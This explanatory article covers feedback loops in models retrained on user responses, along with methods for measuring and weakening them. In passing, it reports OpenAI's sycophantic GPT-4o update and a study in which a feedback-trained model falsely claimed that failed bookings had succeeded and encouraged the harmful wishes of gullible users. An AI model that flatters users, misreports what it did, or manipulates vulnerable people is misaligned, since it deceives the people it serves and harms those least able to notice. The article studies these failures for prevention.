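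They also checked whether the slope of the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the slope fell at all three switches they could test. The other five measures mostly agreed for two of the switches, but for the third, only one showed a statistically significant fall and another suggested a rise. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures but significant on only two.

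The bends do not show that learning from users caused the loss of diversity. The method relies on other influences changing smoothly around the date of a switch, but a new version can differ from the old one in its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss. Any of these could change what people type. The researchers also had to assume that OpenAI's training data resembled the conversations in WildChat. They say they do not know why diversity fell, and call for experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

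The results are also weak evidence for random perturbations. Random copying errors can reduce variety, but so can a chatbot that steadily favours certain topics, or a change in who uses it. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart using WildChat, because it records messages rather than weights and they cannot use it to shuffle the feedback before training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

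OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. During reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's responses using several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

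OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the mistake. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and it did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

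This looks like a systematic push rather than random error. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 1,000 had independently rated a single reply, the approval rate would have had a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points. Testing the new version with users before release was a poor check, because people who reward agreeable answers in training are likely to approve of them in a test.

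The case has something in common with the theory of Zhao and colleagues, since the main reward signal seems to have acted as an anchor that the update weakened. But OpenAI described a single update and withdrew it within days, so the case is not evidence that errors grow from round to round. The update also changed several things at once, so OpenAI's account cannot establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

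Meta ran a clearer test of a similar idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama model to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions that differed only in how much weight this goal had in training.

| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
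|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, apparently because people often used hearts to end a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. The effects grew with the weight, as expected from a systematic push. Chance is also unlikely to explain the additional hearts. Although hearts were rare, a million prompts produced about 1,000 without the new goal and about 1,280 with it, a difference of nearly six standard errors.

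Neither company reported the effect of continuing this kind of training for many rounds. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds, each time on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, because users could not see the error and rated honest reports of it poorly.

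In another test, the model talked to users about problems such as substance abuse. The researchers gave some users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only these users gave higher ratings when it encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage those wishes, while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

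Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat a small minority of users differently, in which case its average behaviour may hardly change. They designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how common such users are.

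## Measuring the loop in a live system and weakening it

OpenAI and Meta published the results of training on user feedback, but neither reported the strength of the loop, and a developer can rarely estimate it from ordinary records. Today's predictions and tomorrow's are strongly correlated in almost any system, with or without feedback, because expensive houses stay expensive and popular videos stay popular. To find out how much of the correlation comes from feedback, the developer has to change some predictions deliberately.

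### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Stefan Wager and colleagues at Stanford and Google, proposes adding a small amount of random noise to each prediction before anyone uses it. The developer records the noise and later checks whether it correlates with the next predictions for the same items. Because the noise is independent of everything else that affects those predictions, any correlation beyond chance must come from feedback.

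Their example is a search engine that predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them. If the engine features the results with high predictions, people click on them more, and its next predictions for those results rise. A developer who knew that featuring was the only source of feedback could measure it by not featuring results for some searches and comparing. In a large company, however, many other programs may use the same prediction, and the noise test detects feedback through all of them.

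Suppose that raising a published prediction by 1 raises the next prediction for the same item by β. If ν is the added noise, then

next prediction = what it would have been without the noise + βν

Now take the covariance of each side with ν. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and is zero if they are independent.) What the prediction would have been is independent of ν, so it contributes nothing. The covariance of βν with ν is β times the variance of ν. Therefore

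β = covariance of the next prediction with ν ÷ variance of ν

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the next predictions on the noise. With *n* predictions, its standard error is about *s*/(σ√*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and *s* is the standard deviation the next predictions would have without the noise.

If *s* is 1 and σ is 0.05, then 100,000 predictions give a standard error of 1/(0.05 × 316) = 0.063. That is enough to detect feedback of 0.5, which is eight standard errors from zero, but not feedback of 0.1, which is 1.6. Detecting feedback of 0.1 at three standard errors takes about 360,000 predictions. Doubling σ would cut this to 90,000.

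The developer can also reduce *s* by subtracting the part of the next predictions that is foreseeable from the present ones before running the regression, as Wager and colleagues do. That part usually accounts for most of the variation. If subtracting it lowers *s* from 3 to 1, the test needs a ninth as many predictions.

### Loops that pass through shared weights

Wager and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and look for feedback through its inputs, such as click rates. The same regression can miss a loop that passes through retraining. Suppose a developer randomly raises or lowers the estimate for each house on the imaginary street by $1,000. The next version gives every house the same estimate, whatever noise each one received, so the regression gives a slope of zero even though ρ is 0.7.

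The developer can fix this by regressing the sale prices, rather than the next estimates, on the noise, which gives the correct slope of 0.7. This slope equals ρ whenever training has no penalty and the model can fit the average response to every item. But individual prices on the street vary by about $9,200, so the developer would need about 8,400 sales to get a standard error of 0.1.

A chatbot's reply is not a number, but a developer could randomise a measurable property of it. For example, they could make the chatbot slightly more agreeable for a random half of its users and compare the ratings from the two halves. This would show how agreeableness affects the training signal, but the developer would still have to retrain the model to see how its weights change.

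### The search-engine pilot

Google was about to connect a search-engine classifier to other predictive systems, and Wager and colleagues wanted an early warning if this created a harmful loop. Their pilot study used about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback. They simulated the feedback with about six invented rules. A typical rule increased one of the classifier's inputs by a random amount if that input was already high and the latest published prediction was positive.

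The simulation covered five periods and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-odds predictions. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a sudden jump where the prediction changed from negative to positive, but the fit was imperfect. The method also had the location of a possible jump as an input.

The pilot is therefore good evidence that the method can find feedback in realistic data, even when the feedback violates the method's assumptions. It doesn't show how strongly real search users respond, because the researchers created the feedback themselves.

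### Costs, slow responses and non-linear feedback

Adding noise with σ = 0.05 raises the mean squared error of the live predictions by 0.0025, which is negligible beside a natural variance of 1. But the harm may fall on a few people, such as a loan applicant just above the cutoff who could be refused because of the noise. If the largest change matters most, Wager and colleagues suggest randomly adding or subtracting the same small amount, so that no prediction moves further than that.

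They also consider using the estimated β to subtract the feedback automatically. If the predictions have a mean square of 1, ignoring the feedback adds β² to the squared error. Correcting it with 100,000 predictions adds 0.0065, of which 0.004 comes from error in the estimate and 0.0025 from the noise itself. The correction therefore reduces the error only if β is above about 0.08.

When users respond slowly, a loop can look weaker than it is. Fybish and Susnjak warn that a loop's effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Suppose the eventual effect of a change is 0.5 and users close half the remaining gap each week. If the developer keeps the same model and noise in place, the measured effect is 0.25 after one week and 0.47 after four. If the developer draws new noise every day, users may never adapt to any of it.

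Keeping the noise constant often means giving each user one shift for everything they see. The sample size is then closer to the number of users than to the number of predictions. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* shows how ignoring such grouping can make standard errors too small, using the average cost of advertising clicks in 234 countries. Treating every click as independent made the standard errors far too small, and treating every search as independent still made them about 10 per cent too small. The paper instead repeats the calculation on many randomly reweighted copies of the data, giving all of a user's records the same weight within each copy, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the standard error.

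Feedback may also be stronger for some predictions than for others. In that case, the developer can fit a curve instead of a straight line, as in the pilot. However, the developer can learn from the noise only how the effect changes with the prediction. If publishing a prediction raised the next one by 2, whatever the prediction's value, the test would find no feedback, and the developer would need independent data to detect the rise.

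### Confidence intervals for the weights

A developer may also want to know how far chance has moved the current weights. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), which Gao and colleagues extended in 2026, provides confidence intervals that account for the loop. The intervals are based on a central limit theorem for the weights, in which the variance includes error carried over from earlier rounds. They require εβ/γ to be below 1, where β is now the smoothness of the loss.

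To calculate the interval, the developer has to estimate the slope of the retraining map. The 2025 paper does this by deploying extra versions of the model alongside the main one, each with a small change to one weight. For example, a company might use slightly different prices in different local markets. The differences between the resulting batches show how responses depend on each weight. The method requires one extra deployment per weight in every round, which is feasible for a pricing rule with five weights but not for a language model.

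In the one-number model with ρ = 0.9 and 100 responses a round, a nominal 95 per cent interval that ignores the loop is the estimate plus or minus 0.20, and it contains the right value only 61 per cent of the time. The correct long-run interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.45.

The narrow interval is correct for a different quantity, the weights that would best fit unlimited responses to the last deployed version. Gao and colleagues found this in several simulations, including one with a router that chooses which language-model responses to sample and then learns from them. The usual intervals covered those weights about as often as they should, but could miss the stable point much more often.

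An interval for the stable point must also allow for the remaining drift. If the starting weights and the stable point both lie within a distance *B* of zero, the 2025 paper widens the interval by 2*B*(εβ/γ)ᵗ on each side after *t* rounds. With *B* = 2 and εβ/γ = 0.9, this adds 1.39 after 10 rounds and 0.02 after 50. Early in a strong loop, uncertainty about the drift can therefore be much larger than the sampling error.

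The paper's simulations used a very weak loop, with a sensitivity of about 0.02, so they hardly tested the allowance for inherited error. The 2026 version includes a controlled simulation with stronger feedback, which gives better evidence that the intervals need this allowance.

Cutler and colleagues instead studied the average of the weights over a long series of updates. Their formula has one extra term for the loop. In the one-number model, this term multiplies the standard deviation of the average by 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 when ρ is 0.9. Averaging many versions still reduces the noise, but much more slowly than it would without a loop.

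### More responses, independent data and regularisation

This table compares three remedies in the one-number model, with ρ = 0.9 and 100 responses a round. Uninfluenced users would average 1.

| Change | Loop strength | Long-run standard deviation | Stable point if users partly conform | Stable point if outputs add to users' own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.229 | 1 | 10 |
| Collect 400 responses a round | 0.9 | 0.115 | 1 | 10 |
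| Take 50 of the 100 responses from users who saw no output | 0.45 | 0.112 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Penalise large weights, with δ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

Collecting more responses reduces only the diffusion. If responses are hard to collect, the developer can have a second model guess the missing ratings, then use the known ratings to estimate and remove the guesses' average error. The 2025 inference paper tested this with 2,000 guessed responses that were 0.2 too low on average. The intervals still had about the right coverage, and they were narrower when the data determined how much weight to give the guesses. But the method assumes that the users who gave ratings are a random sample, and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably are not.

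Independent data reduce both the drift and the diffusion. They must make up a substantial share of the batch, because a small amount can prevent permanent collapse but still leave the model very imprecise, as with the film chatbot. Pooling feedback or resetting users' interests can also weaken some loops, but pooling does not remove biases that all users share.

Regularisation gives the steadiest weights in the table, but its answer for conforming users is the worst, at 0.17 instead of 1. A developer can avoid this error by penalising distance from a trusted reference instead of from zero. If the reference is 1, the two stable points become 1 and 2.5. But if users' own preferences change later, the penalty will keep the model near the old value.

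### Using fewer deployments

Retraining less often reduces the weight's random movement if the developer trains on all the responses collected in between. Suppose users only repeat the model's outputs, so that ρ is 1. Retraining monthly on 100 responses gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.35 after a year, while retraining quarterly on 300 responses gives 0.12. But if ρ is below 1, existing errors take three times as long to fade with quarterly retraining.

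Farina and Perdomo instead choose which model to deploy each time so as to learn as much as possible about where the loop is stable. They have in mind a company, such as a social media platform, that collects hundreds of thousands of responses a day but can release only a few dozen models a year.

The method deploys a candidate model, collects responses, and calculates which way to move the weights to reduce the loss on those responses. It rules out the weights on the other side of the candidate and picks the next candidate from near the middle of what remains. After the last deployment, it calculates how often to use each candidate in a stable mixture.

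With one weight, the method repeatedly halves an interval. In the earlier example, the response is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. Deploying 0.5 produces a response of 1, so the method rules out everything lower. Deploying 0.75 and then 0.625 produces 0 each time, so it rules out everything higher than 0.625. After ten deployments, the remaining interval starts at 0.5 and is 0.001 wide. An equal mixture of 0.5 and the last candidate, 0.501, has a squared error within 0.0005 of the best possible on its own responses.

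The guarantee holds for any link between the weights and the responses, as long as the loss is convex, its slope is bounded and the weights stay within fixed limits. The number of deployments needed to come within *e* of exact stability grows roughly in proportion to *d* × log(1/*e*), where *d* is the number of weights. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore adds a fixed number of deployments. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high precision, no method can manage with far fewer deployments in the worst case.

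The dependence on *d* makes the method practical for something like a credit score with ten weights. It does not suit a language model, which has billions of weights and a non-convex loss. Real users also have to receive predictions from the early candidates, some of which may be poor models. The method does not move the stable point. If outputs add to users' own tendency at ρ = 0.9, the method still leads to 10, only sooner.

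### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to remove the model's influence from the data before training. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They noticed that when such a model trains repeatedly on its own images, the first model's internal representations of different kinds of image become harder to tell apart.

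Their filter is a small classifier that they train once, on the first model's representations of real images. They score each image in the training pool by the classifier's confidence in the image's label, and only the highest-scoring images go into the next round.

They fine-tuned models for five rounds on images of handwritten digits, celebrity faces, and everyday objects and animals. Each round used 1,000 images from a growing pool of real and generated ones. Models that trained only on the latest generated images got steadily worse. For digits and faces, filtering produced images closer to the real distribution than random selection from the same pool did, with comparable realism and variety. For objects and animals, filtering produced more realistic but less varied images than random selection.

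The filter works largely by selecting more of the real images, which increases the share of independent data. It could not do this if the pool contained no real images. Cai and colleagues did not test it on user feedback. That would be harder to filter, because a house price that a seller copied from an estimate looks like any other price, whereas a generated image may have visible faults.

### Signs that a remedy is failing

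| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responses | Diffusion | The extra responses are correlated | Larger batches do not make successive versions vary less |
| Independent data | Both | Users in the independent group hear about the outputs from others | Their responses shift soon after each new release |
| Regularisation | Both | The penalty outweighs the evidence | Errors on independent data grow, mostly in one direction |
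| Fewer deployments | Movement per year | Users are still reacting to an older version | Deploying the same model twice produces different responses |
| Filtering | Drift | The filter discards unusual but genuine responses | The filtered data are less varied than a random sample of known independent data |

### A checklist for developers

1. Save the weights and training data of every version. Decide in advance what result would make you restore an earlier one.
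2. Set aside a random group of users who do not see the model's outputs, if this is safe and practical. Keep some of their responses out of training so that you can use them for testing.
3. Choose the weakest feedback that would matter, and calculate how much noise and how many users you need to detect it.
4. Run the noise test for long enough for users to adapt. Also check the noise against predictions from before the test. Any correlation there beyond chance means that there is a mistake in the records or the randomisation.
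5. Estimate the loop strength with a confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, stop automatic retraining until you have weakened the loop.
6. Compare the point where the model is heading with the responses you kept for testing. If it is right on average but noisy, collect more responses. If it is wrong on average, add independent data or change how the product uses the predictions.
7. Change one thing at a time, then repeat the noise test. Run it again whenever another system starts using the predictions, because that can create a new loop without any change to the model.
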